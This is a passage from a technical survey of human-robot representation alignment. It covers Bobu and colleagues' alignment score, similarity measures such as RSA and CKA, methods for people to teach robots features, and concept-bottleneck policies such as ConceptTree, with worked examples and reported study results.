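Bobu and colleagues want a representation to include everything that matters for the task and leave out everything else. In their example, a cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of dust it sweeps up may tip the dust back onto the floor and sweep it up again, because its representation doesn't include whether it has added dust to the floor. Leaving out what doesn't matter is meant to keep a robot from learning accidental patterns such as "keep to the right". They also want people to be able to understand the representation and teach it with little time and effort.

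They combine the aims in an alignment score:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R)

The matrix F is a linear map that predicts each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the robot's coordinates. For each situation s, the formula sums the squared differences between the predicted and actual features. It then adds up these errors over all situations, using the F that gives the smallest total. The last term subtracts λ, a weight the designer chooses, for each of the dim(Φ_R) coordinates in the robot's vector. Both terms are negative or zero, so scores closer to zero are better.

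The error term captures the first aim, and the penalty per coordinate captures the second. Requiring a linear map captures the third, because people would have to label examples to fit the map, and a more flexible map could need far more of them. A linear map is also less likely than a flexible probe to do the learning itself, a concern that *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) raises about deep networks placed between two representations.

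The fourth aim has no term of its own. Bobu and colleagues argue that a good map nearly achieves it, because the robot can show people example scenes with its translation of each vector. The translation must still be in a form people understand, such as words or pictures.

For example, suppose the person's features are "mug tilted" and "mug near the laptop", each 1 if true and 0 if false. One robot stores the sum and difference of these features, and another stores only the sum.

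| Situation | Person's features | Sum and difference | Sum only | Best estimate from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted, far from laptop | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | (½, ½) |
| Upright, near laptop | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 | (½, ½) |
| Tilted, near laptop | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 1) |

The first robot's vector determines both features exactly. Half the sum plus half the difference is the first feature, and half the sum minus half the difference is the second. Its error is zero and it has two coordinates, so its score is −2λ. The second robot's vector encodes only how many of the two properties are present, not which. The best linear map estimates each feature as half the sum, which gives an error of ¼ + ¼ = ½ in each of the first two situations and none in the third. The total error is 1 and the vector has one coordinate, so its score is −1 − λ.

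The fuller vector therefore scores better when λ is below 1, but above 1 the better score goes to the robot that can't tell a tilted mug from one near the laptop. This threshold depends on how many situations the researchers include. Counting each situation twice would double the error but not the penalty for coordinates, so the threshold would rise to 2. Designers therefore can't choose λ sensibly without considering the set of situations.

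### Aligned but unreadable

A robot that stored the person's two features directly would also score −2λ. Any invertible linear change of coordinates leaves the score the same, because F can undo it. The same freedom allowed the motor command in the first section to have two explanations. As a result, a perfectly aligned vector may mean nothing to the person looking at it. An engineer who reads (1, −1) needs F to learn that the mug is upright and near the laptop.

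A representation can also score well by merely identifying the situation. Suppose a third robot gives the three scenes the arbitrary codes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A linear map can assign any features to each code, so the error is zero and the score is −3λ. That beats the sum-only robot whenever λ is below ½, even though the codes were assigned without regard to mugs or laptops. The definition rules this out in principle because it sums over every possible situation, including new ones. In practice, researchers can test only a sample, and a linear map from a vector of 2,048 numbers can fit almost any labels for 2,048 scenes. The map F is a set of linear probes, one for each of the person's features, so it needs the same checks as other probes.

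Counting coordinates is also a crude way to penalise irrelevant information. A coordinate for the colour of the desk adds a penalty of λ, and so does one for the weight of the mug, which could help the robot carry it. Bobu and colleagues discuss the case of a robot that knows something useful that the person doesn't, such as where a hidden tool is, and suggest that the robot could teach the person. Until the person has learned it, the score penalises that knowledge.

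Like a probe's accuracy, the score doesn't show whether the policy uses the information. This matters less for the use Bobu and colleagues intend, where a robot first learns a representation and then learns a reward or policy from it, because the information only has to be available when the reward or policy is learned. Explaining a finished policy still requires interventions.

### Whose representation?

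Nobody can observe φ_H directly. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews how cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers deal with this. Cognitive scientists usually infer representations from behaviour. For example, Hebart and colleagues (2020) collected 1.46 million answers to questions about which of three objects was the odd one out, using 1,854 kinds of object. They found 49 interpretable dimensions that predicted people's choices well. These dimensions describe how people compare objects, but a person watching a robot carry coffee may pay attention to other things.

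Researchers can instead ask people to label the features, but Bobu and Peng note that people are imprecise when giving numerical values. Errors in the labels become errors in the estimate of φ_H, so a low score may result from poor labels rather than a poor robot representation.

People's representations also differ from one another. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite differences between individuals in concepts as basic as animals, and a comparison of 1,010 word meanings in 41 languages. Words for numbers and family relationships matched best across the languages, while words for common actions matched much less well. This is a concern for robotics because instructions to robots are full of common actions. Even two people who mean the same thing by "bring me the coffee" may care about different parts of the task. One may want it quickly and not mind a mess, while the other may want no spills.

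Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot serving several people could combine everyone's features into one representation, align with each person separately, or start from the combined representation and adapt it to each person. The combined representation is likely to contain features that some users consider irrelevant, so including a feature one user needs can reduce the robot's alignment with another.

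### Four kinds of robot representation

Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and sorted robot representations into four kinds. The first is the raw observations, as in policies trained to map images directly to actions. The second is a set of named features, such as the distance from the gripper to the table. The third is a learned embedding, a short vector that a network computes from the observations. The fourth is a graph, which might connect "mug" to "table" by the relation "on top of".

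| Representation | Includes what matters | Leaves out the rest | Human effort | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Yes, if the sensors capture it | No | Many varied demonstrations | No |
| Named features | Only if someone has thought of it | Mostly, if the set is well chosen | Defining or teaching each feature | Yes |
| Embedding learned without human labels | Not reliably | Small, but may keep the wrong things | Little for users, but designers must choose a training task | Sometimes, to designers |
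| Embedding learned with human guidance | More likely | Small, and more likely to keep the right things | Labels or other input from people | Sometimes, to designers |
| Graph | Only if someone has included it | Depends on its size | Building and maintaining it | Yes |

Raw observations contain the most information, but a robot may need thousands of demonstrations per task to learn which parts matter. Embeddings are smaller, and designers can train them without human labels by giving the network a substitute task, such as reconstructing the camera image or predicting the next one. But a network can reconstruct an image of the desk well without singling out the distance to the laptop. Graphs are easy to inspect but grow quickly, because the number of possible relations rises with the square of the number of objects. Ten objects form 45 pairs, and 100 objects form 4,950.

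VLAs don't fit neatly into this scheme. Bobu and colleagues class end-to-end policies as using raw observations because nobody specifies an intermediate description. But a VLA's feature vectors are also learned embeddings, and its language model has already learned from a large amount of human text. The probing results suggest that simple maps can recover many human concepts from these vectors, even though nobody trained the VLA for alignment.

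The review concludes that, in general, more structure improves alignment but requires more human effort. Only three of the studies it covers measured alignment in a comparable way. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2022) found that embeddings trained with human task data were up to 60% better aligned than raw observations. Bobu et al. (2022) found that features people taught one at a time had a third of the error of raw observations, but this advantage disappeared when the features were noisy.

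The third study, from 2023 and also led by Bobu, found that embeddings trained with human guidance usually beat both raw observations and embeddings trained without it, but scored poorly when there was too little human data. For a seven-joint robot arm, embeddings trained without guidance were no better than raw observations, though they did better in a simple grid world.

Bobu and colleagues used the new score, with λ set to 0.0001, to recompute the results of the two studies Bobu had led. They found the same pattern, which modestly supports their conclusion. The "human" representation in the recomputed results was a known list of one to four features, so the results don't show how well a robot would match a representation that researchers had to infer from a real person. None of the three studies tested graphs, all came before the VLAs discussed in earlier sections, and each shares at least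 one author with the review. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that they offer no practical method for finding the representation with the best score.

### Other measures of similarity

Some roboticists use "human-robot alignment" for a different goal. *HARP-VLA* (2026) matches vectors computed from paired videos of human and robot demonstrations. It tests the match on 93 pairs not used in training, by measuring the distance between the two vectors in each pair and checking whether a human video retrieves its robot counterpart. Matching the vectors helps a robot learn from recordings of people, but both vectors come from neural networks, and neither represents what a person thinks matters.

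Most measures of representational similarity come from research that compares brains and neural networks. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every pair of situations within each system, then correlates the two lists of distances, so it doesn't need to match coordinates. In the mug example, the distances between the person's vectors are √2 for the first two situations and 1 for each of the other pairs. For the robot that stores the sum and difference, they are 2, √2 and √2. Each is √2 times the person's distance, so the correlation is 1. For the sum-only robot, the distances are 0, 1 and 1. This robot doesn't distinguish the two situations that are farthest apart for the person, and the correlation is −1.

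Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of vectors, V and W, with one row for each situation. After subtracting the average of each column, it computes

CKA = ‖VᵀW‖² / (‖VᵀV‖ × ‖WᵀW‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two tables differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a uniform change of scale.

These measures can conflict with the alignment score. The last robot in this table stores the person's two features but multiplies the first by ten.

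| Robot's vector | Alignment score | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum and difference | −2λ | 1 | 1 |
| Sum only | −1 − λ | −1 | 0.32 |
| Person's features, first one multiplied by 10 | −2λ | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The map F can divide the enlarged feature by ten, so the alignment score doesn't change, but RSA and CKA fall because tilt now dominates the distances between situations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains more generally that a fitted linear map can undo changes that still affect RSA and CKA. Procrustes analysis is stricter than a general linear map because it allows only rotations and reflections before it measures the remaining distance. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) conclude in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that similarity depends on how flexible a map the comparison allows, so two representations can be different by one measure and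 identical by another.

Measures that ignore every invertible linear change can make trained and untrained neural networks look alike, because they treat strong and weak signals equally. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, recount that researchers once favoured such measures for comparing networks, but that a 2019 study by Kornblith and colleagues found this problem and proposed CKA instead. Researchers who use the alignment score could check for the problem by also scoring an untrained copy of the robot's network.

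Muttenthaler and colleagues give an example in which each kind of measure misses something. One system uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and another does the reverse. Linear regression treats them as identical, while RSA treats them as very different although they contain the same information. Suppose signal A is the texture of the desk and signal B is the distance to the laptop. A linear map could recover the distance from either system. But a robot that learns from a few demonstrations might pick up the texture first if that signal is much stronger, and an alignment score based on linear regression would not show this risk.

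Representations can match closely by any of these measures and still produce different behaviour. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained two sets of 20 networks to recognise handwritten digits, and pushed the neurons in one set to specialise in particular digits. Both sets were about 98.5% accurate, and both scored about 0.96 on RSA and 0.98 on CKA. But on heavily blurred images, the specialised networks averaged 28.2% accuracy and the ordinary ones 31.8%. An unfamiliar camera view might expose a similar difference in robots.

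Almudévar and Ortega prove that two representations with the same information about the input can support the same tasks. This is consistent with Bertram and colleagues' finding because the proof assumes a perfect decoder, whereas a real policy has only the decoder it learned. Two systems that perform the same task don't necessarily have the same information, since they can keep different information that the task doesn't require.

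The choice of situations can matter even more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski studied this with vowels, whose arrangement is known from the resonances of the vocal tract. They measured how closely 27 speech representations matched that arrangement in 15 languages. Pretrained models scored 0.0545 higher on RSA than simple sound features. Switching to a different set of the same number of vowels changed the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average. Changing only the number of vowels had no measurable effect.

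The alignment score also depends on this choice. If researchers leave out the scene with an upright mug near the laptop, the sum-only robot's error falls from 1 to 0.4, even though the robot still can't tell that scene from one with a tilted mug on the far side of the desk.

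## How can people teach a robot the features that matter?

Demonstrations teach a robot what matters only indirectly, because many features can fit the same movement. Someone who guides a mug of coffee around a laptop may also keep it upright all the way, or may simply like curved paths, as Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*. Suppose the robot scores each path as

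score = w₁ × distance from the laptop + w₂ × curvature

and every path that passes one unit further from the laptop is also one unit more curved. The weights (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) then rank all the paths identically, and more demonstrations in the same scene can't separate them. A network that learns from raw joint and object positions can find many more explanations of this kind.

Researchers can instead ask people about the features first and teach the robot the task afterwards. Most methods for doing this date from 2020 to 2024 and were tested on much smaller networks than a VLA. Those results are outdated for current robots, but newer methods build on them.

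### Moving the arm along one feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced the feature trace, a movement along which one feature steadily weakens. To teach "close to the laptop", a person starts with the mug directly above the laptop and moves the arm outwards until the distance feels safe, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. The person doesn't have to give the feature a numerical value, because the order of the states is enough. A trace of ten states gives 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs in which the earlier state should have the higher value.

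A small network φ learns to turn the state of the arm and objects into a single value. It assigns a probability to the claim that state s has more of the feature than state s′:

P(s ≻ s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

Training minimises

L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − λ Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

The first sum covers the ordered pairs. A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the network gives the earlier state a value of 2 and the later one a value of 1, and 1.31 if those values are swapped. This sum alone would allow one trace to run from 5 to 3 and another from 2 to 0. The second sum therefore pairs the starting points of different traces, and also their end points. It is smallest when the two values in each pair are equal. The setting λ controls how much the second sum counts. Ten traces of ten states give 450 ordered pairs and 90 pairs of starting points or end points.

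Bobu and colleagues first provided the traces themselves, using a real seven-joint arm. About four traces were enough to teach distance to the table or the laptop, but a feature for passing between two objects was still only roughly right after ten. Then 12 people with technical backgrounds taught three features with ten traces each, using a mouse to drag a simulated arm because they couldn't use the real one during the pandemic. Their features were much closer in accuracy to the researchers' than to an untrained network's.

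Whether this led to better rewards depended on how much people had to teach. The comparison method trained a network to find a reward that made expert demonstrations likely, without learning features first. When the robot lacked only one of three features, adding the novices' version of it gave a more accurate reward than the comparison method. When the robot started with no features and used only the novices' versions, the reward was not reliably more accurate. Features taught by the researchers did help in that setting, at least when the reward combined two or three of them. In all these tests, experts supplied the corrections or demonstrations that showed how to combine the features.

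Some features may also be too abstract to trace. For example, a person who wants the robot to move "comfortably" may not know where to start the trace.

### Noticing that a feature is missing

Before anyone can teach a missing feature, somebody has to notice that it is missing. The robot can check this whenever a person pushes its arm. It works out the smallest push, a*, that would have changed its known features by the same amount as the person's actual push, a. Its confidence that the known features explain the push is then proportional to

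1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²)

where ‖ ‖ is the size of a push. Suppose the robot knows only the mug's tilt and height, and someone pushes the arm away from the laptop with a force of 5, which also lowers it slightly. If a downward push of 1 would have lowered it just as much, the difference is 25 − 1 = 24 and the confidence is 1/24, or about 0.04. Most of the person's effort did nothing that the robot can describe. If the person had instead pushed almost straight down, and a force of 4.9 would have been enough, the difference would be about 1 and so would the confidence.

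When confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks for feature traces. It adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to adjust that weight.

A clumsy push can also lower the robot's confidence. Bobu and Peng add that the robot may already have the right feature but have learned it badly, in which case it should ask for more examples of that feature rather than for a new one. Researchers often train several copies of a neural network and treat disagreement between them as a warning. A VLA has no short list of features to compare a push against, so the formula above doesn't directly apply to it.

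### Asking which movements are alike

People can't always break down what they care about into separate features, so in *SIRL* (2023), Bobu, Liu and colleagues show a person three movements and ask which two are most alike. Two paths that keep the mug low and far from the laptop should count as similar even if one goes left and the other right.

The answers train an embedding φ, which turns each movement into a short vector. Let d be the squared distance between two vectors, P₁ and P₂ the two similar movements, and N the odd one out. The loss for one answer is

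max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0)

where α is a margin. With d(P₁, P₂) = 4, d(P₁, N) = 3, d(P₂, N) = 6 and α = 1, the first term is 2 and the second is 0. Training then pulls P₁ towards P₂ and away from N. Once N is further from both than they are from each other, by at least the margin, the loss is zero.

In a simulation with a robot arm, each movement was a list of 2,037 numbers, and a simulated person judged similarity by four features. An embedding trained on 100 of the person's answers was no more useful for learning preferences than an untrained network. With 1,000 answers, it beat every alternative, including a network that learned to reconstruct the movements and networks trained on an equal number of preferences. The networks trained on preferences often did worse than the untrained network, probably because they had picked up accidental patterns.

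Ten people, most with technical backgrounds, then answered 100 similarity questions each. The embedding trained on all their answers recovered the true features about twice as well as an untrained network, which was the only comparison in this study. It also predicted people's preferences better, but the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants found it hard to decide when two movements matched on one feature and differed on another.

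### Adjusting what the cameras pick up

The methods above received object positions as numbers, but a policy that works from camera images has to extract those positions. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) use people's preferences to adjust the vision encoder, extending their earlier paper *What Matters to You?* (2023).

A person ranks three videos of the robot from best to worst. Training adjusts the encoder so that the second-best video ends up closer to the best one than the worst does. To measure the distance between two videos, the method matches their frames in whatever way makes the total mismatch smallest, a calculation known as optimal transport. The same matching then supplies a reward for each new camera image oₜ:

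rₜ = −Σ c(φ(oₜ), φ(o⁺ᵤ)) μₜᵤ

Here o⁺ᵤ is frame u of a video the person likes, c is the mismatch between two encoded images, and μₜᵤ is how strongly the calculation matches the two frames. The sum runs over all frames u, so the robot gets a higher reward when its images resemble the preferred video in the features the encoder has learned.

In one simulated task, the robot had to push objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 sets of videos ranked by a simulated person, it succeeded about 70% of the time. With the competing rewards, its success rate never got much above 10%. Several of those rewards used the same frame matching with ordinary encoders, so the adjusted encoder accounts for most of the gain.

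For tests on a real robot arm, a person supplied 20 rankings per task. The researchers used the resulting reward to rank 200 more examples automatically, then used these to fine-tune a policy trained on 100 demonstrations. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot behaved as the person wanted, over 15 arrangements of each task.

| Preferred behaviour | Before fine-tuning | Adjusted encoder, 20 rankings | Standard reward model, 20 rankings | Standard reward model, 60 rankings | 100 rankings by hand |
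|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up cup by its handle | 20% | 80% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Hold fork by its handle and place it gently | 20% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Hold bag of chips by its edge | 40% | 70% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

Each run accounts for about seven percentage points, so the differences of ten points mean little. The improvement over the standard reward model with the same 20 rankings is much larger.

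The rankings don't include the reasons a video is bad. If the person dislikes one video because the gripper crushed the chips and another because it dropped them, the encoder can represent both as the same kind of failure. That may be enough to improve the policy, but an engineer can't determine the person's reasons from the encoder.

### Letting a language model choose

Often the relevant features are common sense, and a language model can supply them. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) describe such a method, language-guided abstraction, in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*:

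1. Convert the camera image into a list of objects and their properties.
2. Give GPT-4 the list and the user's task, such as "bring me a fruit", and ask which items matter.
3. Make a mask that shows where those items are and blanks out everything else.
4. Train the policy by imitation on the masked images.

The policy never receives the instruction itself. If it learned to fetch a tomato and the user now asks for any fruit, GPT-4 identifies the objects that qualify, and the mask marks them the same way it marked the tomato during training.

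The researchers tested the method on 13 simulated tasks, with 10 to 50 demonstrations each. The simulator supplied perfect object outlines and names. The method needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary imitation learning, including a version that also received the outlines of all the objects. For comparison, eighteen people chose the relevant features by hand. This led to similar performance but took them significantly longer than checking GPT-4's suggestions. The researchers also ran two tasks on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, after a single demonstration of each. The robot completed both consistently, and most of its failures came from wrong object descriptions.

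If GPT-4 leaves the laptop off the list, the mask removes it from the image, and no number of demonstrations can teach the policy to avoid it. To prevent this, people can edit the list, or the policy can receive the original image alongside the masked one. The method also suits objects better than relations such as "further from the laptop than from the wall". *Masked IRL* (2025) applies a similar idea to rewards. A language model uses the instruction and the demonstrations to mark which parts of the state are irrelevant, and training then penalises the reward for depending on them.

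### Asking about what the demonstrations left open

Newer work combines language models with questions to the user. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from the fact that people can't attend to everything while they demonstrate a task. They model the probability of a demonstrated path τ as proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ is the value of feature i along the path, wᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how carefully they attended to it. If βᵢ is zero, wᵢ has no effect on the demonstrations. A person who forgot about the laptop therefore looks exactly like one who doesn't mind where it is.

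A robot can identify which features to ask people about by measuring how much each one varies between their demonstrations. Features that people control carefully vary little, while neglected ones vary a lot. The method compares each feature's variance with the variance in simulated movements that either optimise or ignore it. In scenes with irrelevant objects, GPT-5.2 first removes features that are unlikely to matter to anyone. The robot then names a feature that seems neglected, such as "distance to the laptop", and asks for demonstrations that take it into account.

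In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's own attempt, and after hearing which feature it was unsure about. On a scale where the best and worst test paths differ by 1, the new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward by −0.018, −0.016 and +0.021 respectively. The difference was statistically significant but small. The comparison also favoured the third condition because the robot always named the correct feature and the learning algorithm gave that feature extra weight only in that condition. The result therefore reflects the combined effect of the explanation and the weighting.

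*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker et al., 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with questions in which the robot shows the user two movements and asks which is better. The robot keeps what it has learned about features the user demonstrated well, assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero, and treats the weights of neglected features as unknown. The most informative questions therefore compare movements that differ in a neglected feature, such as the distance to a person. The robot also tells the user to focus on that feature. In simulation, using the earlier demonstrations this way improved results by up to 30.8% over standard preference learning when the robot asked few questions. In a user study, the better-chosen questions and the explanations each helped, and they helped more together.

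The robot interprets the answer as if the user considered only the named feature. Someone who is still thinking about the laptop could therefore mislead it about the distance to a person. Both methods also need a list of candidate features at the start, so they can't detect that the list is incomplete.

None of this work teaches features to a large pretrained policy. Preference methods for VLAs mostly train behaviour directly. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, adapts a method for training language models on desirable and undesirable outputs.

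### Effort, and whose features

The less people have to do, the less control they usually have over what the robot learns.

| Method | Input in the human study | What the robot learns | Can people name its parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | Ten movements per feature | A separate function for each feature | Yes |
| Similarity questions | 100 answers from each of ten people | An embedding of whole movements | No |
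| Video rankings | 20 rankings per task | A vision encoder and a reward | No |
| Language-guided abstraction | A task description, with optional edits | A mask of relevant objects | Yes |

Extra effort also brings diminishing returns. In Tian and colleagues' simulated pushing task, the success rate was about 45% with 25 rankings, 58% with 50, 65% with 100 and 70% with 150. Collecting 200 rankings on their real robot took about a day per task, so the last few percentage points may not be worth an owner's time.

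Reusing what other people have taught can reduce the effort. In the similarity study, the researchers trained the embedding on nine people's answers and used it to learn the tenth person's preferences. It worked about as well as an embedding that included that person's own answers. However, the researchers had told everyone beforehand that the relevant features were the distances to the table and the laptop. The result shows that people's answers can be pooled when they share a set of features, but the study didn't test whether they would share one without being told.

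People with different preferences can use the same features. One participant might want the mug far from the laptop and another might want it close, but both need the robot to represent the distance between the two objects. Video rankings are harder to reuse across people because they mix the features with one person's preferences. Tian and colleagues showed that their reward transfers between robots, but they didn't test transfer between people. The reward's correlation with the true reward was 0.59 on the arm used for training and 0.47 on a different arm.

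### Will scale make this unnecessary?

An alternative view is that a policy trained on enough varied data will learn the right features without anyone teaching them. Some evidence from earlier sections supports this, since probes recover many human concepts from VLAs, and π0.5 followed changed requests much better after training on scenes where the instruction mattered. *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026) also suggests that outside help can hurt. Many developers try to improve VLAs by matching their internal vectors to those of a separate vision encoder. But by the paper's measure of how well a representation is organised for action, every off-the-shelf encoder scored below π0.5 itself, so matching would pull the policy towards a worse representation. These encoders weren't trained on human feedback about features, though, so the result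 isn't evidence against having people teach features to a robot.

The main objection, which Bobu and colleagues make in their 2024 review, is that robotics can't collect data as varied as the text and images used to train language and vision models, and that covering every environment and user with demonstrations is infeasible. Developers have since found more data. *HARP-VLA*, for instance, infers actions from videos of people so that a robot policy can learn from them too. But more data of the same kind may still leave gaps. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) questions the assumption that a policy which predicts movements accurately also preserves the distinctions people make with verbs. Two movements can be numerically close and still differ in a way that matters to the person who gave the instruction.

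No study described here compares extra demonstrations with direct teaching on the same VLA using equal amounts of human time, so their relative value is unknown. In the newer methods, a language model proposes what usually matters and the user decides the rest. Larger models trained on more data could do more of the proposing, but scale can't determine whether a particular user wants the mug beside the laptop today. A robot that already represents the distance between the mug and the laptop may need to ask only one question to find out.

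## Can a policy decide through human concepts and still work?

A robot can learn to represent the distance between a mug and a laptop without using that distance in its decisions. A concept bottleneck makes decisions depend on such concepts. The network first predicts a value for each named concept, then chooses its output from those values alone. A person can read the values, correct a wrong one and see how the output changes. This restriction may reduce performance, and the values explain a decision only if each one represents the concept it is named after.

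Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one coordinate per concept and training that layer to match concept labels. If g turns an input x into concept values and f turns those values into an output, the model computes f(g(x)). Joint training minimises

L = L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

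where y is the correct output, cⱼ is the correct value of concept j, and the sum runs over all concepts. The weight λ sets how much the concept labels matter. With λ near zero, the network can use the coordinates for anything that helps, as an ordinary network does. With a very large λ, training amounts to learning the concepts first and then learning the task from the predicted values. For reinforcement learning, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) puts the usual reward-based loss in place of L_task.

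Koh and colleagues measured how much performance models lose on two image tasks when they decide through human concepts. The models identified a bird's species, out of 200, from 112 attributes such as wing colour, and graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical signs.

| Training | Bird species, share wrong | X-ray grade, typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Both parts jointly | 19.9% | 0.418 |
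| Concepts first, then task | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Each part separately, on true labels | 24.0% | 0.435 |

The bottleneck raised error by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points on birds but did not raise it on x-rays. Radiologists use the same ten signs to assign the grade, which probably explains the difference. Training on the concepts also made them easier to recover. Linear probes on the ordinary network got 9.3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3.1% for the joint bottleneck.

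### Choosing a robot's next skill

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptTree*, use a bottleneck to decide which skill a real robot arm should perform next, such as "open the microwave" or "move the bread to the plate". They build the policy as follows:

1. A language model receives the task description, the available skills and the correct order of steps, and proposes concepts such as "bread inside microwave". The researchers discard any that are redundant, irrelevant or impossible to see in an image.
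2. GPT-5.1 labels each concept true or false in images from five demonstrations. It labels only the first of every 50 frames, and the other 49 get the same labels.
3. A fixed vision encoder turns each image into 512 numbers. A small trainable layer turns these into one value between 0 and 1 for each concept.
4. A decision tree learns to pick the next skill from the concept values at the current step and, in the full version, the previous one.

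The robot then runs without the language models. Unlike trees fitted to a finished network, this tree makes the decisions itself.

Training in step 3 minimises L_concept + λ L_skill, so here λ weights the task instead of the concepts. L_skill is the loss of a temporary linear classifier that predicts the correct skill from the concept values. If the bread is in the microwave and the layer outputs 0.555 for that concept, L_concept adds −ln 0.555 = 0.59 to the total loss. If the classifier gives the correct skill a probability of 0.3 and λ is 0.1, λ L_skill adds only 0.1 × −ln 0.3 = 0.12.

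The four tasks were putting away fruit and snacks (nine steps), heating bread (seven), serving iced cola and storing the milk (nine), and brewing coffee (eleven). The score is the share of steps completed before the first wrong choice, so a robot that makes its first wrong choice on the fourth of seven steps scores 43%. One baseline is a vision-language model that picks each skill directly. Label-free CBM, an older concept bottleneck model, takes its concept labels from the similarity between an image and a phrase. VLG-CBM uses a vision-language model for supervision and a linear classifier for decisions. ConceptSLC uses ConceptTree's concept values but replaces the tree with weighted sums. Every method in the table has information from the previous step.

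| Method | Fruit and snacks | Bread | Cola | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 43.1% | 68.0% | 19.6% | 5.5% |
| Label-free CBM | 34.4% | 11.7% | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| VLG-CBM | 56.4% | 28.9% | 24.7% | 17.1% |
| ConceptSLC | 100.0% | 79.7% | 87.3% | 18.2% |
| ConceptTree | 94.9% | 84.6% | 95.1% | 37.1% |

ConceptTree did best on the three harder tasks, though on coffee it averaged only about four correct steps before its first mistake. That figure comes from five test episodes and varied widely between training runs. On the other three tasks, its scores exactly match appendix results for which the researchers picked the best tree depth, so they may be slightly inflated. The comparison shows that a robot can choose skills through named concepts, but it doesn't show how much the bottleneck reduces performance, because it doesn't include an ordinary network trained on the same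 demonstrations.

Label quality mattered most. When Wen and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1's labels with labels based on image-text similarity, scores fell sharply on every task and the trees grew larger. Removing the skill loss did less damage. Trees with at most four levels were enough for most tasks.

The bread task also shows the effect of a missing concept, since none of its 11 concepts covers whether the bread has been heated. When the bread is in the open microwave, the robot should close the door if the bread still needs heating and take the bread out if it has been heated, but the concept values are the same in both cases. ConceptTree scored 35.7% without the previous step. Adding that step more than doubled the score, because the door was open at that step if the bread still needed heating and closed if it had been heated.

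### Correcting one decision

In one episode, the bread was already in the microwave and the robot should have closed the door, but the tree's output was to open it. Wen and colleagues traced the error to a single test on the path through the tree.

| | Value of "bread inside microwave" | Threshold | Branch | Next skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 0.555 | 0.578 | Not inside | Open microwave |
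| After correction | 1.0 | 0.578 | Inside | Close microwave |

The method finds the test to change by comparing the path taken with every path that ends in the correct skill. It picks whichever of these shares the most steps with the path taken, and returns the concept at which the two separate. In the snack task, it identified "cabinet door open", which had a value of 0.20, below the threshold of 0.29, even though the door was open. Correcting this value changed the choice from opening the cabinet to putting a box of crackers inside.

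The diagnosis is precise, and the paths average only three to six tests. But the procedure works only if the correct skill is known in advance. The researchers illustrate it with one case per task and don't report how often a single correction is enough. Correcting a value also doesn't improve the layer that produced it, so the robot may misjudge the next image in the same way.

The tree shows why the robot closed the microwave instead of opening it, but not how the arm moved. Separate neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning with human help, carry out each skill. If the gripper misses the handle, the tree doesn't show why. The scores also leave out much of this difficulty, because whenever the tree chose wrongly, the researchers recorded the error and had the robot perform the correct skill before continuing. They report that such skills can succeed more than 90% of the time. If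 each motion succeeded exactly 90% of the time and failures were independent, all seven motions in the bread task would succeed in 48% of runs.

### Concepts in game-playing agents

In reinforcement learning, concept bottlenecks have exposed a mistake that heat maps missed. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents for nine Atari games. Each agent receives a list of objects and their properties, calculates relations such as distance and speed with fixed formulas, and chooses an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that the correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's is above 0.99.

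When the researchers made the opponent invisible, this agent and ordinary deep agents dropped to about the level of random play. The deep agents' saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. Removing the opponent from the list of objects produced an agent that could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

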